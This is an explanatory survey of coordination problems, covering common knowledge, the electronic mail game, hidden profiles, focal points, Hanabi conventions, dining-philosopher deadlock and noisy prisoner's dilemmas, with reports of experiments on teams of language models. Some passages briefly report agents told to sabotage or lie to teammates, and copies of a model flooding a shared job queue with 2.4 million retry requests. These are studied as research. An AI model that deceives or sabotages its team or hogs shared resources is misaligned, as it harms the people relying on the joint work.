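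Ten muddy children would need ten levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows", but the generals need every level, and each delivered message adds at most one. Halpern and Moses prove that when generals attack under a faultless procedure, the attack must be common knowledge. They also prove that if messages can fail, exchanging them cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge anyway. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates their related theorem that when there is no limit on how long delivery may take, it can never become common knowledge that a message has arrived.

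Programs that share a single memory avoid the problem. If each program knows exactly what is in that memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge among them all.

### The electronic mail game

Accepting a 99% chance of joint action instead of a guarantee, as many people would, may not solve the generals' problem. Rubinstein (1989) showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game*, where the players' computers automatically confirm each message, then confirm the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost.

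Morris and Shin (1996) retell the game with generals and slightly simpler payoffs in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. The enemy is prepared with probability 0.2, and only the first general finds out whether it is. If the enemy is unprepared, his computer reports this to the second general's computer, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive. Each message goes missing with probability e, here 0.01. A general earns 1 from a joint attack on an unprepared enemy and 0 from staying put. He loses 3 if he attacks alone or attacks a prepared enemy, so he should attack only if he is more than 75% sure of success.

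Each general knows only how many messages his own computer has sent. The table lists the first few ways the exchange can end.

| Messages sent (first general, second general) | What happened | Probability | Who cannot tell this row from the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Enemy prepared, no report | 0.2000 | Second general |
| 1, 0 | Report went missing | 0.0080 | First general |
| 1, 1 | Confirmation went missing | 0.0079 | Second general |
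| 2, 1 | Reply to the confirmation went missing | 0.0078 | First general |

If the second general has received nothing, either the enemy is prepared or the report went missing. He is 96% sure that the enemy is prepared, so he stays put.

Now take the first general when he knows that the enemy is unprepared but has received no confirmation. Either his report went missing, which has probability e, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − e)e. The probability that his own report went missing is therefore

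e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e).

If the first general receives no confirmation, the probability that the report was lost is always more than one half, and here it is 50.3%. This holds however reliable the channel is, because one of the two messages must have failed, and the confirmation could fail only if the report had arrived. If the report was lost, the second general has received nothing and stays put. The first general therefore sees less than an even chance of a joint attack, and stays put too.

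Suppose the second general has received the report, his computer has confirmed it, and he hears nothing more. By the same calculation, his confirmation probably went missing, and he knows the first general won't attack without it. So he doesn't attack either, even though he knows that the enemy is unprepared. The same reasoning applies to whoever sent the third message, the fourth and every later one. When the enemy is unprepared, the computers send about 100 messages on average before one fails, but the generals never attack.

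Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the result still holds when the timing of the messages is less rigid and more realistic. It also holds for more than two players who meet publicly, as long as they never all meet at once.

### How much certainty joint action needs

Rubinstein's argument depends on each general counting only his own losses. Morris and Shin point out that if the generals can be relied on to follow orders, the best orders are for the first general to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and for the second to attack once he has received a single message. Under these orders, they attack together on 99% of the nights when the enemy is unprepared.

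Generals who are a team in the strict sense, with identical payoffs, need only an agreed plan, not orders. Suppose that if either general attacks alone, both receive a payoff of −3. If the first general has received no confirmation, his expected payoff is −1.01 if he attacks and −1.49 if he stays put. Staying put is worse because the second general may well have received the report and be attacking alone. The first general therefore keeps to the plan and attacks. The generals who fail to coordinate in the electronic mail game have compatible goals, but each bears his own risk.

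Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, studied a weaker substitute for common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if every agent believes it with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that every agent believes it in this way, and so on without end. According to Morris and Shin's survey of later results, players who can coordinate when the structure of the game is common knowledge can also coordinate nearly all the time when it is only common p-belief, provided p is close enough to 1, but they cannot do so without common p-belief.

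In the electronic mail game, the enemy's unpreparedness never becomes common p-belief for any p above one half, however many messages arrive. If there were a set of exchanges after which both generals could safely attack, it would have a shortest member. After that exchange, one general would think it more likely than not that the exchange was one message shorter, and so outside the set.

Suppose instead that a lookout reports to each general separately, that each report goes missing 1% of the time, and that nobody confirms anything. A general who hears the report is 99% sure that the other has heard it too. When both have heard it, it is common 99% belief that the enemy is unprepared. If both generals plan to attack on hearing the report, a general who hears it expects a payoff of 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96 from attacking, and they attack together on 98% of the nights when the enemy is unprepared.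 *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) makes the same point with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. How reliable the messages must be depends on the payoffs.

Even a high p does not make every kind of joint action possible. In an example from Morris and Shin, agents each choose a point on a continuous scale. They want their points to be close together, and some points would be better for everyone than others. If it were common knowledge which point was best, they could always choose it. With p even slightly below 1, the only equilibrium is to choose the same point every time, whether or not it is the best.

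In the electronic mail game, the confirmations prevent the generals from coordinating. Without them, the first general would be 99% sure that his report had arrived, and would attack. When he expects a confirmation and none comes, he is just under 50% sure. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, therefore let the players choose whether to communicate, at some cost. This game has several equilibria. In one, the players send a single message and coordinate whenever it arrives, because the sender expects no answer and silence doesn't make him doubt that the message arrived. In another, they ignore messages altogether.

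De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, notes that expectations can also keep players demanding a long chain of confirmations, but he argues that such chains would not last. Suppose Rowena invites Colin to the cinema, and both expect several confirmations. Messages cost a little, so she sends none if there is no good film or she means to stay at home. Colin then receives what looks like her reply to a confirmation he never sent. He should conclude that she wants to go, not that she is cheating, and go too. This makes the earlier confirmations unnecessary, so only equilibria with at most one confirmation survive. The argument requires Colin to interpret a surprising message as Rowena intended. Morris is less optimistic, arguing that the original failure may persist even when players can choose whether to communicate.

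Engineers usually accept a small failure rate. If one order in ten goes missing, sending five copies reduces the chance of losing them all to 1 in 100,000, provided the failures are independent. Morris and Shin think that a usually accurate channel is enough for most computer systems, since processors follow the rules their designers give them. They add that designers often want a guaranteed minimum performance as well as a good average. Halpern and Moses describe weaker goals that real systems can often meet, such as having every processor act eventually, or within a fixed time of the others.

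*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) applies this thinking to teams of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. It argues that such teams have familiar problems of computer networks, including consistency conflicts and communication overhead. The engineers' solutions may not transfer as easily, because an ordinary processor programmed to attack on the first message will do so, whereas a language model may decide for itself that a missing reply is a bad sign.

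People respond to the difference between shared and common knowledge, though less sharply than the theory suggests. Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014) had participants choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would receive only if the partner made the same choice. More of them chose to work together when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger had told both or each had learned them privately. In coordination games run by Cooper and colleagues (1992) and Charness (2000), non-binding messages helped players reach the more rewarding outcome.

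One likely reason is that people don't follow a chain of "he thinks that I think" to its end. A general who believes the other stops after a few steps can reasonably attack after a long enough exchange of messages, so imperfect reasoners can do better here than perfect ones.

### When the decisive fact goes unsaid or unheeded

A perfect channel removes all these difficulties but leaves another. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers, X and Y. All four know the same three facts in favour of X, and each also knows one fact of its own in favour of Y. If all the facts are equally important, the complete set favours Y by four to three, but each agent knows three facts for X and only one for Y.

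In the five-agent example, a majority vote was as good as pooling the signals, because the signals were independent. Here a vote would be unanimous for X, because it would count the same three facts four times. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

Discussion does not automatically correct this. If each agent mentions one of its four facts at random, each fact about X comes up with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%, and each fact about Y with probability 25%. Even if nobody is biased, the group hears more about X because more members can mention each fact about it. The agents could avoid this by agreeing to report everything they know. If communication uses no resources and is perfectly reliable, dispersed information need not cause any loss, so any remaining shortfall comes from the lack of such an agreement or from error.

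Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile task in 1985, with groups of students choosing a student body president. The groups seldom chose the best candidate when the facts in that candidate's favour were spread among the members, but they usually did when every member had all the facts.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a version of the test on the company's own language models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment or buying property. The evidence they all had favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have led the group to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, in 400 episodes for each model. Groups of Mythos 5, the best-performing model, chose the right option by majority in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models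 did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent that held all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

The comparison with a single agent rules out the possibility that the models could not judge the evidence. It also shows how poorly the weaker groups did. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting by coin toss would have chosen the right option in 31% of episodes. The scores cannot be used to determine how often the decisive facts went unmentioned and how often the group heard them but did not change its mind. Anthropic notes that research on people has found both problems.

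A team may do worse than its best-informed member because it doesn't know who that member is, or because it knows and still doesn't use that member's knowledge. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two causes. In one task, based on the student president studies, four agents ranked four candidates, and each agent had facts about one candidate that the others lacked. The teams' error was 66% greater than that of their best-informed member. When the experimenters told the agents which of them was the expert on each candidate, the difference fell to 17%, with a standard error of about 18 points, so there may have been no difference left.

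This fits poorly with Pappu and colleagues' general conclusion that recognising the expert is not the main obstacle. Their other tests support that conclusion better. When one agent held all the hidden facts about the candidates, naming that agent reduced the excess error only from 99% to 74%. In a task about which items to keep after a crash landing on the Moon, naming the expert made no clear difference.

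The transcripts suggest that this happens because non-experts compromise with the expert instead of deferring. In one, the expert on the Moon task explained that a portable heater was little use, because the crew would be on the light side and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed a compromise that moved the heater up to eighth place. Teams whose non-experts compromised more tended to do worse on the Moon and candidate tasks, and teams whose non-experts deferred more tended to do better, though these are only correlations. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable contributes to the tendency to compromise, but they did not test this.

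These ranking tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models that were already old in 2026, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about newer systems. Pappu and colleagues also gave question-and-answer tests to teams that included stronger models. Even when the team knew which member was strongest on a given question, it scored below the share of questions that at least one member got right. This standard is demanding because it counts lucky guesses, and these teams beat their best single model on four of the five tests. Pappu and colleagues also cite Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), who gave leading models 65 hidden profile tasks and found failures similar to those of people.

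Making agents trust a lone dissenter more could fix the hidden profile problem, but it would also make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right option about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

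Pappu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in teams where they had told one member to sabotage the ranking. The sabotage hardly hurt the teams' results, probably because the teams tended to average their members' opinions, which diluted the saboteur's advice as well as an expert's. The trade-off may not be inevitable, since Mythos 5 was the best of Anthropic's models both at using facts held by a single member and at resisting a lone liar.

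## Several good joint plans and no agreed way to choose among them

Agents can share a goal, know all the same facts and understand their game perfectly, and still fail because the game has several good equilibria. Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten identical levers, without seeing or hearing each other. Each earns 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so they can only choose at random, and on average they match one time in ten. If they had agreed on a lever beforehand, they would earn 1 point every time, so without an agreement each loses an average of 0.9 points.

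### Focal points and conventions

People often do much better than chance in such games. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. When he asked people to match a partner in naming heads or tails, 36 out of 42 said heads. He called such an option a focal point. It stands out, so each person expects the others to choose it and to expect the same of them. A focal point need not have any other advantage, and which option is focal depends on who is playing. Schelling's respondents, for example, lived around New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central.

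A shared history can also help agents choose among joint plans. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) describes a town where the telephone exchange cut off every local call after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. The residents came to expect that the original caller would ring back. A convention is a shared expectation of this kind, which lets people settle on one of several workable joint plans. On Lewis's account, people follow a convention because they expect others to, they would have followed a different one if others had, and all of this is common knowledge. The telephone problem has the same structure as the restart game, but "caller" and "called" serve as the labels that the two maintenance programs lacked.

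Neither idea helps with the ten levers, because no lever stands out and two strangers have no history. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes this game and then lowers the payoff of one lever to 0.9. Both strangers should now pull that lever, which earns 0.9 because it is the only one of its kind. Choosing at random among the nine better levers would earn only 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. Making one lever worse reduces the loss from having no agreement from 0.9 to 0.1.

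A game can also have too many focal points. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play a game in which one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another carried a big red arrow. Either lever works if both players choose it, but Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

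### The best equilibrium and the safest one

Agents may agree on which equilibrium is best and still not reach it. In the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
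| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant, because it gives both hunters more, and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this, risk-dominant means that hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either, since hare earns 3 and stag earns 2 on average. A hunter should hunt stag only if more than 75% sure that the other will too. The two fishing crews on the lake were also in a stag hunt, but their threshold was exactly 50%, so neither equilibrium was risk-dominant.

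Theorists have not settled which equilibrium rational players should expect. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflict, but Harsanyi dropped that priority in a 1995 version of the theory.

It helps if the hunters care about each other. Suppose each wants the largest total catch. Hunting stag is then worth 8 if the other does the same and 3 if not, and hunting hare is worth 3 if the other hunts stag and 6 if not. The confidence a hunter needs that the other will hunt stag falls from 75% to 37.5%. But both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, so they can get stuck there, as the two workshop managers could.

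Talking beforehand may help less than it seems, as Aumann argued in 1990. On the lake, even a crew that means to overfish earns more if the other crew holds back. It would promise to hold back whether or not it meant to, so a careful listener learns nothing from the promise. This problem does not arise in the table above, because a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other hunter does.

### Why large groups fall to the worst equilibrium

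Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested a larger version of this game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds without talking. In each round, everyone chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

The numbers are like levels of effort on a task that is only as good as its weakest part. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 when another chooses 1 earns $0.10. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all the players prefer the equilibrium at 7.

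In the first round, about a third of the 107 students chose 7 and only two chose 1. After each round they learned the lowest number in their group, and most then lowered their own. Within a few rounds the lowest number was 1 in every group, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing it. When the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a high number, nearly everyone moved to 7, so the students evidently understood the game. When the experimenters restored the cost, the groups fell to 1 again.

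Some of the same students then played in pairs. Almost all the pairs that stayed together reached 7, even though these students had just watched larger groups collapse. Students who changed partners every round did well less consistently.

Much of the difference arises because a player in a larger group must be surer of each of the others. Suppose each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then better than choosing 1 if there is more than a 50% chance that all the others choose 7. A player with one partner needs to be just over 50% sure of that partner, but a player with 15 others who choose independently must be about 95.5% sure of each one, because 0.955¹⁵ is about one half. The students in the large groups could therefore be quite trusting, and right about most of the others, and still do best to choose 1.

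A group can sometimes avoid the collapse by starting small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) began with pairs and slowly added people who had seen the group's earlier play. These groups often kept a higher minimum than groups that were large from the start. The method takes time, and someone has to control who joins and when.

### Partners that learned separately

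Designers usually train AI agents for cooperative games by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works, and an agent from another training run may settle on a different one. Agents with different conventions can play very badly together, as happens in the card game Hanabi. Each player in Hanabi sees the others' cards but not their own, and the players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number so that they can play cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25.

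Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the leading self-play method of the time. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with their own training partners but 2.52 with one another. For example, one agent named a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner interpreted this as "play your second card".

The task of playing well with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting is called zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers who cannot discuss the game their agents will play but can agree beforehand on a general method of training. Their proposal, other-play, uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. In training, the agent plays with a copy whose labels have been shuffled at random. It looks for the plan π that maximises

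the average, over all relabellings φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the plan. If "red" means "discard your first card" but reaches the partner as "blue", the code fails in training and the agent gives it up.

Other-play raised the score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also had to predict which cards were playable, they scored 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. In a small trial, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. One weakness of the method is that the designer must know the symmetries. Another is that some arbitrary codes remain despite the shuffling, such as one agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

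Researchers have since nearly closed the gap in Hanabi. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used a standard self-play method with an unusually large bonus for keeping choices random, which discourages the agents from committing to an arbitrary code. After training, each agent took the action it rated most likely. Two-player teams of agents from separate training runs averaged 24.45, against 24.48 for agents playing with their own training partners. With a smaller bonus, teams from separate runs averaged only 15.45. The method fails in some other games. If a good plan requires one agent to take a step that lowers the team's score unless its partner responds correctly, too much randomness in training makes the partner look unreliable, and the agent learns to avoid the step.

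Agents that score well with partners trained by the same method may still play badly with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with stand-ins for human players, built from more than 100,000 recorded two-player games. A self-play agent averaged 10.16 with the stand-ins, and an other-play agent averaged 13.91. The best result, 21.04, came from off-belief learning, which trains an agent to interpret earlier moves without assuming that its partner was following a code. The stand-ins scored 22.76 with each other. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43, and 9.91 when its instructions described the human players' conventions, but it played only 100 games, and results from a model this old are weak evidence about current models.

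*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how far people playing Hanabi go beyond what hints literally say. For every card played, it calculates the chance of failure given only the literal hints and the visible cards. Human pairs failed 26 percentage points less often than these calculations predicted. This doesn't prove that the players used a convention, because a partner who simply tends to point out playable cards would have a similar effect. The players also came from a website whose community publishes a convention system.

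People took about the same risks with three AI partners, playing cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing if the hints were taken literally. With an agent that chose and interpreted hints by their intention, people failed on 14.4% of plays. With an agent that gave informative hints but did not choose them to convey an intention, they failed on 34.4%. They seem to have trusted a convention that this agent did not share.

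Language models make the same mistake with one another. In a game that Hayler and colleagues adapted, Alice sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess adds 10 to their shared score, and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without affecting the score, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which subtracts 5. If they have already agreed what the light means, they can use it to score 10. Otherwise they should remove the wall and score 5, because Bob would read the light correctly only half the time, and their average score would be zero.

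Pairs of different models mostly scored well below 5, so they lost points to agent error as well as to the lack of agreement. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that any code would be arbitrary but used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention. Models that wrote programs for the game often matched the animals to the light settings in order, but they disagreed about whether "on" or "off" came first. Alphabetical order would not have been safe either, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

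Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose to remove the wall. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose to remove it more often when they reasoned for longer. But GPT-5.6 Sol chose to remove it far less often than GPT-5.2, so greater capability does not reliably solve the problem.

### Copies that choose alike

Coordinating with a copy should be easier, because both agents are likely to find the same option natural. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), models from the same family coordinated better on focal-point tasks, though people did better on one of them. But the advantage is not dependable. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5% of the time instead of 75%, and otherwise switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

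Similarity is a handicap when agents need to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in single-round games without communication. In most two-player games, the commercially hosted models and several of the freely downloadable ones scored above the Nash equilibrium baseline, especially when they had to choose the same action. The downloadable models scored below it when they had to choose different actions, and most models scored below it in team games with three actions.

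Anthropic saw the same tendency in larger groups. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model came online together to write a computer game. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that retried 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

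Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and some will run on different models. The job queue may also be partly a prisoner's dilemma, if an agent gets more of its jobs through by asking more often. The branch names are a clearer example of a coordination problem, because no agent gained anything by choosing a name that others had taken.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) studied the problem under more controlled conditions in *DPBench*, using Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, every fork is taken and nobody can eat, which computer scientists call deadlock. Because the philosophers have identical instructions and positions, a sensible rule that they all follow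 can cause deadlock.

When five copies of a model acted at the same time without exchanging messages, deadlock ended 25% of episodes for GPT-5.2, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5, 70% for Grok 4.1, 77% for Llama 4 Maverick and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in only 13% of episodes, because they rarely all did the same thing. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 episodes, so GPT-5.2's result is not clearly different from the random agents'.

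Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the arrangement, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock, but their results support a weaker claim. Changing the arrangement made a very large difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model on which they tested most of the changes. The five models also differed a good deal under the same arrangement.

### What it costs to choose

The table shows how several of these changes affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, including how many meals the five philosophers managed per step.

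| Arrangement | Episodes with deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before acting | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Told to consider what others will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Told to delay at random | 0% | 0.275 |
| Told which fork to take first, by seat number | 0% | 0.733 |
| Acting in turn | 0% | 0.057 |

Assigned roles worked best. Philosophers in even-numbered seats reached for the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats for the left, so some neighbours reached for the same fork. The one who missed it held no fork and so could not block anyone else. Following such a rule takes almost no effort, but somebody has to number the agents and write the rule beforehand. The rule can also break down if an agent cannot perform its role. If the "primary" copy in the restart game is down 10% of the time, the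 server stays down in those cases unless a backup can tell that the primary has failed.

Agents can break ties randomly without being numbered. If thirty agents had each added a random four-digit number to their branch name, all the names would have been different about 96% of the time. The numbers must come from a real random source, since copies of a model asked to make up a number may well choose the same one. Where agents compete for a single slot, randomness wastes time. If n agents each try with probability 1/n, exactly one tries with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 37% for 30 agents. The rest of the time, either no agent tries or several collide. This is still far better than 117 successes in 2.4 million requests, but it works only if failed attempts do little harm, which isn't true of a double restart.

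The random delay in the table was similarly slow. Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe that instruction inconsistently, in one place as a random delay and in another as an asymmetric rule that left one philosopher with fewer meals.

Turn-taking prevents collisions because each agent sees what the others have done before it acts. It was the slowest arrangement for Gemini, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain because the paper is unclear about whether a step under turn-taking contained one action or a full round. Agents can also still be too cautious when they take turns. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of these episodes, mostly because they kept waiting until time ran out.

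Messages helped only when the agents had several rounds to adjust to one another. Three rounds used four to five times as many model calls, and the agents then did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

Agents that disagree about who should go first can use a shared signal to decide. Imagine two delivery robots at opposite ends of a narrow corridor. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes earns 2 and the other earns 1. If both wait, they earn nothing, and if both go, they each lose 1. Without a signal, the only equilibrium in which both follow the same rule is for each to go with probability 1/2, which earns them 0.5 each on average. If both see the same fair coin flip, and one goes on heads and the other on tails, they earn 1.5 each on average. Neither gains by disobeying the coin, because the robot whose turn it is to wait earns 1 by waiting and would lose 1 by going,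 while the other earns 2 by going and would earn nothing by waiting.

This is a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies* (1974). A device draws a joint plan at random and tells each agent only its own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey. A traffic light is a familiar example. The robots still earn 1.31 on average even if each independently misreads the coin 5% of the time. But both must be able to see the coin in time, and someone must have decided beforehand which robot heads stands for.

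Developers who can't foresee the game can at least agree on general principles. Hayler and colleagues gave their models a short instruction to avoid any signal or role that they could swap for an equally good one. In the cat-and-dog game, the models then consistently removed the wall. The instruction reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, in games that gave the agents time to build their own convention, the instruction led them to keep choosing the safe option instead.

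## Repeated dealings in which actions are misread

Agents that meet repeatedly can make their cooperation depend on how the other has behaved. This can keep them cooperating even where a single meeting would end in mutual defection. But it requires each agent to see what the other did. If agents sometimes misread each other's actions, two that want to cooperate and punish only defection can end up punishing each other.

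### How one mistake becomes a feud

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, an agent always earns more by defecting. Over many rounds, however, a defection that gains 2 extra points today may lose the agent more than that later.

The best-known rule for this game is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments whose results the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in the early 1980s. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, found that its success depended on the tournament's design, the exact payoffs and how success was measured.

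Noise can enter in two ways. An agent may slip and do the opposite of what it meant, so that both agents see the unintended action. Or it may act as it meant to while the other agent misreads the action. Tit-for-tat players respond the same way to both kinds of error. The table shows two such players after A slips in round 3.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | No errors so far |
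| 3 | defects | cooperates | A slips |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | Each copies the other's last action |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | Each copies again |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | Each copies again |
| 7 | defects | defects | A copies, but B slips |
| 8 | defects | defects | Each copies the other's last action |

From round 4 onwards, each agent defects to punish the other's defection, and from round 5 the defection being punished was itself a punishment. They take turns earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round, until there is another error. The feud ends if the agent due to defect cooperates by mistake. If the agent due to cooperate defects by mistake, as B does in round 7, both then keep defecting.

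To find the long-run result, let ε be the probability that an action comes out reversed. Each round's outcome depends only on the previous outcome and on new errors, so the outcomes form a Markov chain. In the table below, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with A's action first. Each row gives the probabilities of the next outcome, given the current one.

| Current outcome | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
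|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

*Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) gives the general method, which is to find probabilities that stay the same from one round to the next. Here every column of the transition matrix adds up to 1, as every row does, so if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, each has probability 1/4 in the next. Because errors can lead from any outcome to any other, no other set of probabilities stays the same, and the probability of each outcome approaches 1/4 from any starting point.

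In the long run, the agents spend a quarter of their time in each state. They cooperate 50% of the time and earn (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 on average, the same as if both chose by tossing a coin. The error rate ε doesn't affect these averages, only how quickly cooperation declines. The probability that an agent cooperates in round t is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ᵗ. With an error rate of 1%, this falls to 75% by about round 34 and to 57% by round 100.

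### What it costs to forgive

The simplest fix is generosity, in which an agent sometimes cooperates even after a defection. Suppose both agents forgive with probability g. An agent that deliberately defects gains 2 extra points at once. In the next round the other agent punishes it with probability 1 − g, and the defector then loses 3 points if it has gone back to cooperating. A patient agent therefore has no reason to defect as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, which means g is at most 1/3. If g is higher, occasional defection raises its total score.

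With g at 1/3 and an error rate of 1%, the two agents cooperate 97% of the time and earn 2.97. Most of the loss under tit-for-tat therefore comes from the rule, and very little from the noise itself. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that play returns to mutual cooperation after an error under a broader class of generous rules, whereas under tit-for-tat it may not. It also notes that an apparent error may be a ploy.

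The next table compares this repair with several others. The first two columns of figures show how two agents do in the long run if both follow the rule and each errs 1% of the time. The last two show what an exploiter and its partner earn if only the partner follows the rule and neither errs. The exploiter defects in every round, except against tit-for-two-tats, where it defects in every other round.

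| Rule | Cooperation | Average payoff | Exploiter earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 97% | 2.97 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 99% | 2.99 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97% | 2.95 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 98% | 2.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that plays tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so a single slip does no further damage. But an exploiter that defects every other round never triggers punishment and earns more than it could by cooperating.

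Win-stay, lose-shift means repeating the last action if it earned 5 or 3 and switching if it earned 1 or 0. After a slip, both agents defect once and then return to cooperation. But an agent using this rule keeps switching back to cooperation even against an agent that always defects. With these payoffs the defector averages 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating, so even slight impatience makes defection the better choice. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that the rule is stable only if errors are rare enough and cooperation brings a large enough benefit relative to what the cooperator gives up. If agents take turns instead of moving at the same time, every stable cooperative rule based only on the previous round requires them to forgive defection at random.

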